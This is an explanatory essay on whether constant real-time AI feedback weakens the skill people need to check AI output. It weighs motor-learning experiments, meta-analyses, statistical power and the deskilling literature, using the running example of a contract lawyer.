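# Real-time AI feedback and the human skill needed to check AI

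## What is the worry about constant AI feedback?

Augmented feedback is information about a person's performance that an outside source, such as a coach, a display or an AI system, adds to what the person can sense unaided. Some experiments on learning movements have found that people who receive it constantly, or while they are still moving, do very well in practice but worse than others once it stops. According to the guidance hypothesis, proposed in the 1980s, this happens because learners come to rely on the feedback. The worry is that the same thing happens to the many people who now work with AI systems that comment on what they are doing as they do it. If it does, the drop in their unaided performance matters most when they have to check the AI.

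Suppose a lawyer in her first job reviews supplier contracts with an AI system that underlines problems as she reaches them, such as a missing liability cap or a notice period that contradicts the schedule. She corrects what it underlines, and her finished contracts have no errors. Some years later, the system underlines nothing in a contract where two clauses, each harmless alone, together let the supplier exit without paying. The firm employs her to catch problems like this that the system misses. Whether she catches this one depends on what she learned from the thousands of contracts she reviewed before, and her record with the system switched on is poor evidence of that.

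The case is invented, but the arrangement is common. AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?* (2026), an article from the association of US medical colleges, reports that more than 80% of US physicians said in 2026 that they use AI in their work, over twice the share in 2023. *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion article from the World Economic Forum, reports that human experts get about 65% right on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, while the leading model gets about 94%. It observes that company policies and some laws still promise that a person will oversee the AI, and argues that the AI is meanwhile taking over the practice that keeps that person competent. The person may not catch the AI's errors. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) cites a study in which more than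 a third of advanced medical students missed a language model's wrong answers to clinical scenarios.

### Performance and learning

Psychologists distinguish learning from performance. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as a lasting change in what someone knows or can do that also holds in new circumstances. Performance is how well the person does during practice or right after it.

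People can perform better during practice yet learn less from it. In a 1979 experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, Shea and Morgan taught people three arm movements, each of which involved knocking over three of six small wooden barriers in a set order. One group made all 18 attempts at one pattern before starting the next, while the other made the same 54 attempts in an unpredictable mix. The first group moved faster during practice. But the mixed group did better overall when tested ten minutes and ten days later, and the gap was largest when the test also mixed the patterns. Rohrer and Taylor saw a similar reversal in 2007 with people learning to calculate the volumes of four solid shapes. Those who practised one shape at a time solved more problems during the session than those who mixed the shapes, but fewer a week later.

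Both experiments give good reason to distrust practice scores in general, but neither varied the feedback, so they don't show whether constant feedback inflates those scores.

Learners are also poor judges of the difference between performing well and learning. Soderstrom and Bjork review research in which people took their own success in practice as a sign of how much they had learned, and sometimes preferred the worse way of practising. So the lawyer's confidence would not prove that the lawyer had learned. In Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, says programmers can perform at a high level because they are "borrowing skills from the AI", without developing those skills themselves.

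The standard method is therefore to measure learning with a later test, taken without the aid. The delay matters too. When Stelmach trained people to climb a ladder in 1969, the group that got little rest climbed fewer rungs in training than the group that got plenty, but had caught up by a later test. A test at the end of the session would mostly have measured fatigue.

### Kinds of feedback and kinds of test

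Concurrent, or real-time, feedback comes during an action, and terminal feedback comes after the attempt is over. In *Effects of self-control of feedback timing on motor learning*, Akizuki, Takeuchi and colleagues (2025) asked people to squeeze a cylinder with a force of 100, then 400, then 250 grams, for ten seconds each. One group got concurrent feedback from a monitor that drew their force over the target line as they squeezed. Another group got terminal feedback. They squeezed in front of a blank screen and saw the two lines for 30 seconds afterwards. Researchers use the term "knowledge of results" for feedback about the outcome of an attempt, such as "forty grams too high".

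Feedback also varies in relative frequency, which is the share of practice attempts on which people get feedback. It was 100% for both of these groups, and would have been 50% if they had gotten feedback on only every other squeeze.

A retention test is a later test of the task people practised, without the feedback they had in practice. Akizuki and colleagues brought their participants back after a week for four scored squeezes with no on-screen feedback. A transfer test changes the task or the conditions. In a 1986 badminton study, players practised serves from one side of the court and later had to serve from the other side as well.

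The lawyer's AI gives her something close to concurrent feedback at a relative frequency of 100%. It isn't strictly feedback when an underline appears before she has formed a view, because the underline then gives her the answer instead of a comment on her own attempt. To test her retention, someone could give her supplier contracts with planted faults some weeks after she last used the system. To test transfer, they could give her leases instead. Both tests would measure her unaided performance, which is how well she does with the AI switched off.

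Such tests yield grams, seconds, exam marks or missed clauses, and researchers who want to compare them need a common scale. They use an effect size, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD

Here M₁ and M₂ are the two groups' averages, and SD is their pooled standard deviation. In *Standardized mean differences in meta‐analysis*, Gallardo‐Gómez, Richardson and Dwan (2024) use the example of a trial of exercise for older hospital patients. The exercise group averaged 3.2 on a scale of physical function and the comparison group 3.8. Each group had 125 patients, and the standard deviations were 2.5 and 2.9. The pooled SD is therefore √((2.5² + 2.9²) / 2), or about 2.71, and d is (3.2 − 3.8) / 2.71, or about −0.22. The letter g stands for d with a small correction for small samples.

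By a common rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 puts the average member of the better group above roughly 69% of the other group. Gallardo‐Gómez and colleagues note that some methodologists dislike the rule because the importance of a difference depends on the setting. For example, a small drop in the share of faults reviewers catch may be trivial in a newsletter but serious in a cancer clinic. Gallardo‐Gómez and colleagues also advise double-checking any effect above 1, since dividing by the standard error instead of the larger standard deviation inflates the result.

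### Losing a skill and never gaining it

The lawyer started as a beginner, so the risk was never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because assistance was there from the start. A partner who had read contracts unaided for twenty years before getting the same system may instead suffer deskilling, the loss of a skill they already had. The terms come from medicine. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing them together, along with "mis-skilling", which is learning wrong habits from an AI's mistakes. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, call the beginner's problem "upskilling inhibition".

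To show deskilling, a researcher has to test the same people, or at least comparable ones, before and after the AI arrives, whereas showing never-skilling requires comparing beginners who learned with the AI to beginners who learned without it. One person can be at risk of both. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that a clinician with long general experience may still meet a condition she barely knows.

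A lack of skill is different from inattention. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag, and a reviewer whose skill is intact can fall into it by no longer looking. An error missed during ordinary work therefore does not show whether the reviewer lacked skill or attention. Testing the reviewer with the AI off comes closer to showing which.

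For some time, people wrote about deskilling far more than they measured it. Natali and colleagues searched the medical literature and found 22 papers that dealt with it substantively. Six reported interviews about what people believed or expected. The other sixteen were reviews, essays and opinion pieces. Researchers have since measured it in groups including endoscopists and software engineers, but the AAMC article still reports little empirical evidence that AI use will lead to widespread deskilling among professionals.

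### Bainbridge's argument

The worry is older than real-time AI feedback. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial process plants, with examples from the flight deck. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to operators, who usually watch the machinery and take over when it fails. But physical skills fade without use, and operators develop knowledge of how a plant behaves by using it, and recall it readily only if they use it often. An expert who has spent years watching may have become a novice again. Something has probably gone wrong by the time operators take over, so they need more skill than usual despite being out of practice. They may be unable to tell whether an odd reading means that the plant is faulty or that they misjudged their own last action. Bainbridge also noted that former manual operators ran the automated plants of the day, and that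 later generations could not be expected to have their skills. She thought that the systems that least often need human intervention may therefore need the most spending on human training.

The five-page paper relies mainly on reasoning, supported by studies of operators and pilots, and does not measure how fast skill fades. Bainbridge comes very close to the question of constant AI feedback in a passage she labels as speculation, where she wonders how much an operator would learn about a process if the display presented it so well that he could take it in without thinking. Thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* returned to the argument with case studies from three fields, and concluded that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. That is a considered judgement about systems, and the paper did not measure operators' skill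 either.

### What would have to be true

For constant AI feedback to endanger the checking of AI, three claims have to hold:

1. Constant assistance leaves people with less skill than they would otherwise have kept or gained.
2. The skill they lose is the one that checking requires.
3. Nothing else takes its place.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next, so each needs its own test, in turn.

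Even for simple laboratory movements, results conflict on whether constant assistance reduces the skill people retain. In the squeezing experiment, people who received concurrent feedback were the most accurate group during practice, but a week later they were less accurate than those who had received terminal feedback. In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, however, people retained a new arm coordination better when sound feedback accompanied every attempt than when it accompanied half of them. Neither result can be assumed to apply to contract review, because reading a contract is not much like these movement tasks.

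The difference between doing a task and checking it is easy to overlook. The World Economic Forum article describes a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and raises the question of when she would lose her feel for a strategic omission. The question is fair, but the article has no data on it. One could equally argue that a lawyer who reviews drafts all day gets a lot of practice at reviewing. The relevant skill is checking, the ability to find errors in an output from one's own knowledge. How far that skill depends on being able to produce the output oneself is an open question.

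Some skills are fine to lose. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told the AAMC that he can no longer read a map and does not mind. People might not need the skill of checking AI either, if a second AI system checked the first or a few well-trained specialists checked for everybody. Bainbridge had already questioned a similar proposal, the use of automatic alarms, by asking who would notice when an alarm stopped working.

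The AI may also improve faster than its reviewers' skills decline. Suppose an AI makes 10 errors in every 100 contracts and a skilled reviewer catches 80% of them, so 2 get through. If a later version makes only 2 errors per 100 contracts, the firm is no worse off with a reviewer who catches nothing. This made-up example treats all errors as equal. If the remaining errors are the costly ones, or ones that only an expert could have caught, the firm is worse off even though the same number get through.

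## How could constant feedback weaken a skill?

The best-known account of how constant assistance could weaken a skill is the guidance hypothesis, which Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter set out in a 1984 review of research on knowledge of results. Psychologists already agreed that people improved faster in practice when they got more feedback or more precise feedback, but few had then tested the same people without feedback. The review found a handful of studies that had, and in some of them the people whose feedback had made practice harder did better on the later test.

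According to the hypothesis, constant feedback weakens a skill because learners rely on it to guide them to the right movement. This nearly restates the finding without an explanation of what relying on feedback does to a learner. Researchers have proposed four explanations, and more than one could be true.

### What reliance might consist of

Suppose a woman is learning to move a lever in exactly one second, and a screen shows her time after every attempt.

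She may stop judging her own attempts. When she moves the lever, she can feel how fast her arm travels and hear the lever stop. She learns to use that information by guessing whether an attempt was slow and then finding out. If the screen always shows her the result first, she has no reason to guess, and once the screen is off she can drift far from the target without noticing. She lacks error-detection capability, the ability to tell without outside feedback that an attempt was wrong and by how much.

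She may also correct errors that need no correction, because nobody moves in exactly the same way twice. Suppose her aim is perfect but her times vary around one second with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. After an attempt that happens to be 15 milliseconds slow, she should change nothing. If she speeds up by 15 milliseconds instead, and corrects every attempt this way, each new attempt contains its own chance error plus the reverse of the previous one. The two variances add, so her standard deviation rises to √2 × 20, or about 28 milliseconds. *New Conceptualizations of Practice* (Schmidt and Bjork, 1992) suggests that a learner whose attempts vary too much may never settle on a stable version of the movement.

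Constant feedback may also weaken a skill by becoming part of it. A learner who always sees her score on a screen may learn a routine of moving, reading the number and adjusting, which breaks down when there is no number to read. *Bimanual Coordination Learning with Different Augmented Feedback Modalities and Information Types* cites an aiming experiment by Proteau and colleagues in which people who had practised more depended on the feedback more. But the missing number cannot be the whole explanation, because constant feedback in practice can lead to worse performance even when the test provides feedback. Schmidt and Bjork describe an experiment in which Winstein and Schmidt gave some people feedback on every attempt and others on only half, often at first and rarely by the end. The people with less feedback did better later, even on a test that gave feedback on every attempt.

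Finally, she may watch the screen instead of attending to her arm. This is most likely with concurrent feedback. In *Baseline GABA+ levels in areas associated with sensorimotor control*, people who trained with concurrent visual feedback did better than those who trained with terminal feedback while the feedback was available, and worse without it. The researchers suggest that the terminal group had learned to judge errors from bodily sensation, but they inferred this from the scores. *Acoustic spectral feedback in vocal learning*, a 2026 review of visual displays in voice training, proposes something similar but describes the support as partial. In one study it cites, people who had ten weeks of concurrent visual feedback did better than the control group in training, but scored about the same once the feedback stopped.

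### Feedback in batches

The idea that learners stop judging their own attempts has been tested most directly. *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training* (Schmidt and Shapiro, 1988) reports several of these tests, which were run for the US Army. The question mattered to the Army because a soldier may learn to shoot on a range where he gets a precise score for every shot, and later have to fire through smoke and dust without seeing whether he hit anything.

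Summary feedback leaves learners room to judge their own attempts, because they see the results of a whole set only after the last one. Lavery tried this in 1962 with three groups. One got feedback after each attempt, another got a summary after every twenty, and the third got both. The summary-only group was the least accurate in practice but kept its accuracy in later tests without feedback. The other two groups lost much of theirs. The group that got both had also seen the summaries, so the summaries alone cannot have protected the skill. More likely, the immediate feedback undermined it.

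In Schmidt and Shapiro's Experiment 1B, 72 students pushed a slide along a track, reversing direction twice, and tried to take exactly 1,000 milliseconds. An experimenter plotted each time on a graph. Some students saw the graph after every attempt, others after every 5, 10 or 15. The groups therefore got much the same information but waited different lengths of time for it. Everyone practiced for 140 attempts, then made 30 without feedback ten minutes later and another 30 after two days.

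Schmidt and Shapiro measured bias and consistency separately. Bias is how far a person's average time is from the target, in either direction. Consistency is how tightly the times cluster around that person's average. If the target is 1,000 milliseconds, someone who takes 1,040, 1,060 and 1,050 milliseconds is consistent but has a bias of 50. Someone who takes 900, 1,000 and 1,100 has no bias but is much less consistent.

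During practice, students who saw the graph more often showed less bias. Their bias averaged 22.3 milliseconds if they saw it after every attempt, and 31.8, 48.4 and 52.1 milliseconds if they saw it after every 5, 10 and 15 attempts. Ten minutes later, the groups did not differ reliably overall. After two days the order had reversed, with a bias of about 51 milliseconds for students who had seen the graph after every attempt and about 26 for those who had seen it after every 15.

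Schmidt and Shapiro print those last two figures with the labels swapped, which would reverse the result, but this is almost certainly a mistake. They begin the same sentence by stating that bias grew as the number of attempts in a summary fell. In the discussion, they write that longer summaries led to smaller errors and that the fifteen-attempt group lost little or nothing over the two days, although one item in a list there repeats the mistake. Schmidt, Young and colleagues (1989), in what appears to be the journal version of the experiment, also report smaller errors after longer summaries. Schmidt and Bjork's later account agrees.

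The difference after two days was only just statistically significant, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up just under one time in twenty if the schedule had no effect. The 1989 paper also reports a failed prediction. The guidance hypothesis implies that there is a best length for a summary, because learners who wait too long get too little guidance. The researchers looked for that length but found that longer summaries were better, up to the maximum they tried, fifteen attempts.

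The students with frequent feedback probably learned the movement itself, but they seemed to lose their sense of where the target was. Their consistency on the two-day test was close to everyone else's. During practice they had been slightly less consistent than the others, as one would expect if they were over-correcting, but the difference was small enough to be chance. As the two-day test went on, the students who had seen the graph after every attempt or every fifth attempt got worse, while those who had seen it after every fifteen attempts got better. Schmidt and Shapiro write that it was "as if they were drifting off target and did not know it". The pattern fits a weak ability to detect errors, but it was not statistically significant, and the experiment did not ask students how well they thought they had done.

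### Guessing before the answer

If people build the skill by judging their own attempts, making them do so should help. Hogan and Yanowitz reported such a benefit in 1978, but the participants who judged their attempts during practice kept doing so in the final test, so it was unclear whether judging had helped them learn or only helped them concentrate on the test.

Experiment 1C separated the two. On each of 120 practice attempts, half of the 64 students guessed their time before they saw it, while the other half waited the same nine seconds without guessing. Some students in each half also guessed during the tests. Guessing made no reliable difference during practice. In the test ten minutes later, students who had guessed in practice were slightly less consistent, with no reliable difference in bias. After two days they had less bias. Both differences only just reached significance. The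 reduction in bias came almost entirely from the men. Men who had not guessed in practice had nearly twice the bias of men who had, while guessing made essentially no difference for women.

Schmidt and Shapiro expected a larger effect in Experiment 2C, where another 64 students had to make the movement in 550 milliseconds. A faster movement leaves less time to notice and correct an error along the way, so judging the movement should be more clearly separate from making it. But after two days the average bias was 45.4 milliseconds for those who had guessed in practice and 48.5 for those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results again differed by sex. Men who had guessed did better than men who had not (37.2 against 54.7), while women who had guessed did worse than women who had not (53.5 against 42.3). Men had benefited in the earlier experiment too, so only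 the women's result changed, from no effect to harm, although Schmidt and Shapiro call the new pattern the opposite of the earlier one. They offer no theory that would predict either pattern. Because nobody predicted the difference and it changed between experiments, it is poor evidence of a real difference between men and women.

The researchers had one plausible explanation for the weak results. In a questionnaire after another experiment, most of the students who had not been told to guess said they had guessed anyway. If the same happened in Experiments 1C and 2C, those experiments compared people who guessed aloud with people who mostly guessed silently. But this explanation could excuse any failure to find a benefit from guessing, because the researchers could always say the other group had guessed too, so a fair test needed a group that could not guess.

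### Feedback with no gap

Experiment 3C created such a group by giving students feedback before they could guess their error. A digital timer stood just above the end of the track. Twenty-six students saw their time the instant they finished. For another 26, the experimenter kept the timer covered for eight seconds while they rested. The last 26 also waited eight seconds, but had to guess their error before seeing their time. The running digits were a blur, so the students with instant feedback probably could not use them to adjust the movement while making it.

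All three groups ended their 90 practice attempts at about the same level, but the group with instant feedback got there soonest. Six minutes later, the groups still did not differ reliably. After two days, the students who had received instant feedback showed the most bias and those who had guessed showed the least, with the third group in between. The groups ranked the same way on consistency, and their differences were significant on both measures.

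This is the clearest result in the series, but it has weaknesses. Schmidt and Shapiro report the same test statistic for bias and for consistency, which may be a copying error, and the consistency figures imply several times as much scatter as in most of their other experiments. The test also compared all three groups at once, so it does not establish that guessing worked better than waiting. Finally, everyone had 13 seconds between attempts, so the students with instant feedback had to remember their last result for 13 seconds before they could act on it, while the others had to remember it for five. The instant-feedback group might have learned less for that reason, but then they would probably have struggled in practice too, and they improved fastest.

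When Schmidt and Shapiro repeated the comparison with 60 students in Experiment 4C, instant feedback again produced the worst results. After two days the average bias was 120 milliseconds with instant feedback, 78 with a delay and a guess, and 60 with a delay alone. But individuals within the groups varied so much that these differences were not significant. Across the four experiments, making people guess helped in two and failed to help in two. The evidence that instant feedback does harm is more consistent, but the effect was significant in only one of the two experiments that tested it.

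Swinnen, Schmidt and colleagues published a journal article in 1990 whose title states that instantaneous knowledge of results degrades learning. *Effects of augmented feedback delay on neural correlates of feedback processing* (Margraf, Krause and colleagues, 2026) cites it for comparisons of instant feedback with delays of 3.2 and 8 seconds, and as evidence that a short delay can improve retention. That agrees with Experiment 3C, but it may not be fully independent confirmation. Experiment 3C also used an 8-second delay, and Swinnen took charge of several experiments in the army project, so the 8-second comparison may well be the same data. The 3.2-second comparison looks like a separate test.

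People who choose when to receive feedback often learn more than people who get the same schedule without a choice. In *An interpolated activity during the knowledge of results delay interval*, Carter and Ste-Marie (2017) gave learners another task between the attempt and the feedback. The advantage of choosing disappeared, so learners apparently do something useful in that interval. *Self-controlled feedback is effective if it is based on the learner’s performance* argues that they estimate their errors, since choosing helps most when people decide after an attempt, once they have something to judge. Both papers infer this error estimation from performance on later tests.

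Margraf and colleagues looked for signs in the brain that people judge their own errors while they wait for feedback. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 33 students who practised an arm movement and received feedback either 1.5 or 7 seconds after the relevant part of it. The brain's response to the feedback differed more between hits and misses after the short delay. If the longer delay encouraged students to judge for themselves, the signals that usually accompany noticing one's own mistake should have been stronger before the feedback arrived. The researchers could not detect those signals under either delay. They point out that signals from the movement's three turning points may have blurred together, so the students may still have been judging their errors. Nobody has yet directly observed this self-assessment in this kind of task.

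### From movements to checking

Error-detection capability is the part of the guidance hypothesis that bears most directly on AI. Over-correcting by a few milliseconds has no obvious counterpart in contract review. A student who has to notice that her movement ran long and a lawyer who has to notice that two clauses conflict must both recognise an error that nobody has pointed out. When an AI system underlines a clause before the lawyer has made up her mind about it, she is in much the same position as the students who saw the timer at once.

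Schmidt and Bjork argue that practice prepares people for a later test to the extent that it exercises the same mental processes, even if the two look different. If a job consists of finding errors unaided, practice in which something else always finds them first doesn't exercise the skill the job requires. Schmidt and Bjork also cite a study by Schooler and Anderson of people learning the programming language LISP, in which less frequent feedback made performance worse during practice but improved retention. The effect may therefore not be confined to movement, though the study tested how well people retained their own skill, not how well they could find faults in somebody else's program.

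There are also good reasons to doubt the parallel. The students judged their own movements partly by sensations in their arms, and a lawyer reading an AI's draft has no such sensations. The students also knew that a movement could only be too fast or too slow, whereas a contract can go wrong in ways the lawyer has never seen. Even for movement, the link to error detection is indirect. Schmidt and Shapiro report how accurately the students moved but not how accurately they guessed, a measure of error detection that Schmidt had used as early as 1972.

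The timer was also always right. A lawyer who knows that her AI system sometimes underlines harmless clauses has to decide whether each underline is justified, so she gets some practice in judging, which the students with instant feedback never got. She gets no practice on the clauses the system doesn't underline, unless she reads them as if the system were not there.

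## Do the movement experiments bear this out?

The squeezing experiment varied when the groups got feedback but not how often. In the arm-coordination experiment, everybody heard the feedback while moving, and the groups differed in how often they heard it. Both results could be right, even though they seemed to conflict, because the timing of feedback and its frequency are separate questions.

### During the attempt or after it

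Akizuki and colleagues ran the squeezing experiment with 42 young adults in three groups of 14. One group got concurrent feedback, one got terminal feedback, and the third chose between the two before each squeeze. Everyone made four squeezes without feedback and then twelve with it, and took the retention test a week later. The score was roughly the average gap between the force people applied and the target force, so lower was better.

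Throughout practice, people with concurrent feedback made the smallest errors and people with terminal feedback made the largest, although the terminal group improved from each set of four squeezes to the next. A week later, the average error was 11.0 grams for the concurrent group, 6.7 for the terminal group and 5.2 for those who had chosen. The difference between the concurrent and terminal groups is an effect size of about 0.9, which is large by the usual rule of thumb. But with only 14 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.7.

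The experiment bears on never-skilling rather than deskilling, because the people given concurrent feedback had little skill to lose. Their errors after a week did not differ reliably from their errors before practice. The terminal group's improvement also fell short of significance, and only the people who chose their feedback clearly improved.

Practice with concurrent feedback was also less frustrating. People who had it rated their frustration at 10 out of 100, while those with terminal feedback rated theirs at 43.

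Reliance on the screen could explain the result, but so could the fact that only the terminal group had practised under something close to test conditions. A further test with the screen on would have helped. If the concurrent group had then done best, it would be misleading to say that they had simply learned less, because they would have learned to squeeze with a screen, which is a different skill from squeezing without one.

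Akizuki and colleagues are cautious about how far the result extends. Their task depends heavily on vision, so it is especially vulnerable to any harm from a visual display. The task is also simple, and the participants were all healthy young adults who practised it only twelve times.

Their second experiment tested whether choosing the timing helps in itself. Seventeen people chose the timing before each squeeze, and another 17 each received the exact sequence that one of the choosers had picked. After a week, the choosers' average error was 4.9 grams and the others' was 8.6. The effect size of about 1.3 is large enough to deserve double-checking, especially since McKay et al. (2022), in *Meta-analytic findings of the self-controlled motor learning literature*, could not distinguish the average benefit of such choices from zero.

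The results for the people who had no choice fit the idea that the timing of feedback mattered, though. These people received concurrent feedback on about 44% of their squeezes. If the harm grew in proportion to the share of concurrent feedback, the averages from the first experiment would predict an error of 6.7 + 0.44 × (11.0 − 6.7), or 8.6 grams, which matches their actual error. With groups this small the match is partly luck, and different people took part in the two experiments.

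Other experiments have had similar results. Akizuki and colleagues cite Schmidt and Wulf (1997) and two more studies from the 1990s as evidence that people do worse on a retention test once concurrent feedback is gone. But they also cite studies that found concurrent feedback useful. In one, people learned to shift their weight, and those with less skill benefited most. In another, concurrent visual feedback helped older adults learn a grip-force task much like the one Akizuki and colleagues used.

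Trials in medical training have used harder tasks. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles*, Sattelmayer, Elsig and colleagues (2016) found four randomised trials that compared concurrent with terminal feedback. Three retested the students or junior surgeons after a delay of five days to six weeks. One taught physiotherapy students to press on a joint with the right force, another taught trainees to position an artificial hip socket, and the third taught colonoscopy on a simulator. When the three were pooled, people who had received concurrent feedback did better by 0.35 standard deviations. The difference was not significant, and the plausible range ran from 0.78 in favour of concurrent feedback to 0.08 in favour of terminal feedback. These trials show no sign that concurrent feedback harmed retention of these skills, and weakly suggest that it helped.

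The review's summary nevertheless stresses an advantage for terminal feedback. This advantage comes from a transfer test in the colonoscopy trial, where 30 medical students faced a changed task and those who had received terminal feedback did better by 0.94. One trial with 30 people is weak evidence, and the feedback differed in content as well as timing. The concurrent group heard about how they were handling the instrument, while the terminal group heard about their results. Sattelmayer and colleagues also rated every trial in the review as being at high risk of bias, because learners and teachers knew who got which treatment.

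Akizuki and colleagues list the same colonoscopy trial among the studies that agree with theirs. The trial's transfer test results do agree, but its results on the retention test, the kind of test Akizuki and colleagues used, leaned slightly in the opposite direction.

### Every attempt or only some

Early experiments on feedback frequency had a design problem. Ho and Shea in 1978, and Johnson and colleagues in 1981, taught people to move something a set distance and gave everyone feedback ten times. People who got feedback on every attempt made ten attempts, while people who got it on a tenth of their attempts made a hundred. The second group was much more accurate on a later test without feedback, but the extra practice could explain that, so the experiments could not show that less frequent feedback helped.

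Schmidt and Shapiro tried to fix this in Experiment 1A of their army project. Forty-eight students aimed to push the slide along its track, with two reversals, in 550 milliseconds. Sixteen of them made 102 attempts and learned their time after each one. Another sixteen also made 102 attempts but learned their time only after every third (a relative frequency of 33%). The last sixteen made 34 attempts with feedback on all of them, so they received the same amount of feedback as the 33% group with a third of the practice.

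During practice, the 33% group made somewhat larger errors and improved more slowly than students who had constant feedback for the same number of attempts. Ten minutes later, the two groups performed very similarly. After two days, the constant-feedback group started the test with small errors but got worse as it went on, while the 33% group stayed level. That decline resembles the drift in the experiment with summary graphs. However, none of the differences in the later tests was close to significant, and Schmidt and Shapiro call the results "only weak support" for the hypothesis.

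The summary at the front of the same report makes a stronger claim, that a lower relative frequency "results in superior retention". The experiment did not show this, and it was the only frequency experiment the project had finished analysing, so an army trainer who read only the summary would have been misled.

Better support comes from the 1990 experiment mentioned earlier, in which Winstein and Schmidt gave some learners feedback on only half their attempts at moving a lever in a set pattern. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer, in *Does Frequent Augmented Feedback Really Degrade Learning?*, put the advantage of less feedback in that study at a substantial 0.67 standard deviations. But they point out that the first experiment in the same article found no harm from constant feedback. And since the people with less feedback got most of it early on, the advantage may come partly from how the feedback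 was spread over practice, as well as from its quantity.

More recent experiments have not settled the question. In *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning* (Marco-Ahulló, Villarrasa-Sapiña and colleagues, 2024), 60 young adults balanced on a seesaw platform for twelve 30-second practice periods. Depending on their group, a screen showed them how far they were from level during all, two thirds, one third or none of the periods. Only the group that got feedback in two thirds of the periods had improved by the next day. The researchers conclude that this supports the guidance hypothesis.

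The evidence is weaker than that. The groups changed differently over time, but when the researchers compared them directly, no group was significantly better than any other at any point. A significant improvement on one schedule but not on another doesn't show that the first is better, since an improvement can fall on either side of the threshold for significance by luck. The guidance hypothesis also doesn't explain why people who got feedback a third of the time, and so had more chance to practise without it, failed to improve. The training also didn't carry over to a seesaw that tipped sideways instead of back and forth.

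### What happens when researchers pool the experiments

When experiments disagree, researchers can combine them in a meta-analysis, which converts each result to an effect size and takes the average, usually giving more weight to larger studies. Three meta-analyses have covered feedback frequency.

Marschall and colleagues combined 40 studies in a 2007 meta-analysis. People who received constant feedback did better during practice, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, but people who had received less feedback did better on tests at least 24 hours later, by an average of 0.22. The guidance hypothesis predicts this reversal. Both differences were statistically significant but small, and Marschall and colleagues calculated that three more studies with no effect would have brought the average on the later tests below 0.2. They also measured consistency separately from accuracy, and found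 that less feedback made no reliable difference to consistency a day or more after practice.

They then looked for conditions under which the reversal was stronger. It appeared in laboratory tasks such as moving a lever, where less feedback gave an advantage of 0.38 on late tests, but they found no systematic pattern in sports movements such as golf putting. The advantage also grew with practice, to 0.55 in studies with more than 90 attempts. The abstract includes another condition, that people are adjusting the speed or force of a movement they already know, but the results section shows no significant effect for tasks of that kind alone.

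These breakdowns are suggestive at best. Marschall and colleagues examined twenty subgroups, some with only a few studies, and with that many comparisons a few will look impressive by chance. Also, on tests soon after practice, the advantage of less feedback was significant among the studies they rated poor but not among those they rated good.

*Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* tests a narrower claim, that the benefit of less feedback shows up only after a delay. Researchers in this field have long believed this, and it was the pattern with Schmidt and Shapiro's summary graphs. The analysts registered their plan in advance and compared tests taken soon after practice with tests taken about a day later. They found 74 suitable articles and could extract usable numbers for 37 studies, with 1,145 people. Less feedback gave an advantage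 of .06 on the immediate tests and .21 on the delayed ones. The difference was in the expected direction, but a gap at least that large would turn up nearly half the time if the delay made no difference.

The third is *Meta-analysis of the reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance* (McKay, Hussien and colleagues, *Psychology of Sport and Exercise*, 2022). Marco-Ahulló and colleagues appear to mean this analysis when they report the conclusion that more research is still needed to confirm the guidance hypothesis. About three in four of the existing studies had too little statistical power, and the literature may be biased towards clear-cut results.

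Two analyses found almost the same figure for delayed tests, 0.22 and 0.21, but this agreement is weak confirmation because researchers who search the same literature for the same comparison will find many of the same experiments. If those experiments share a bias, it will affect both averages.

### Small experiments and missing results

An experiment is underpowered when it has too few people to detect the effect being studied. In small groups, the large differences between individuals can easily hide a modest effect or make one appear where none exists. In Experiment 1A, for example, two of the groups were treated identically for their first 34 attempts, with feedback on every one. Their errors should have been about the same during those attempts, but Schmidt and Shapiro were surprised to find that they were not. If chance alone can produce such a gap between two groups of 16, a similar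 gap between groups that were treated differently is hard to interpret.

Suppose less frequent feedback improves later performance by 0.2 standard deviations, about what the pooled results suggest for delayed tests. An experiment with two groups of 16 would then get a significant result only about 8% of the time. It would need nearly 400 people per group to get one 80% of the time. Marco-Ahulló and colleagues calculated that their balance experiment needed only 14 people per group because they assumed an effect of 1.3, taken from earlier published data.

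Low power is more misleading when combined with publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results. With two groups of 16, the measured difference has to reach about 0.72 to count as significant. If the true effect is 0.2, every experiment that finds a significant effect will overstate it at least threefold. If only those experiments are published, readers will see a series of large effects, and a later researcher may rely on them to plan another experiment that is too small.

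A weaker version of it occurs inside published papers, when authors print full figures for the results that worked but write only "not significant" for the rest. A meta-analysis can't use a result without figures. Marschall and colleagues also counted the studies they had to leave out. On late tests, 15 of the 25 studies with usable figures supported the reversal, compared with 4 of the 23 without. The published average of 0.22 comes entirely from the first, more favourable group.

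They counted every non-significant result as a failure to support the hypothesis, which is a harsh standard for small studies that may have missed a real effect. But they applied it equally to both sets, so it does not explain why the sets differ so much.

Marschall and colleagues also describe an influential 1989 paper in which Wulf and Schmidt reported 23 separate results on constant versus reduced feedback. Six were significant, and only one of those supported the reversal. In their discussion, Wulf and Schmidt drew a general conclusion from that one result.

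In the neighbouring field of attention and movement, researchers widely agreed that learners do better when they attend to the effect of a movement, such as the flight of a ball, than when they attend to their own body. McKay et al. (2024), in *Reporting bias, not external focus*, reanalysed that literature with methods that allow for missing results, and concluded that the average benefit was small to nil.

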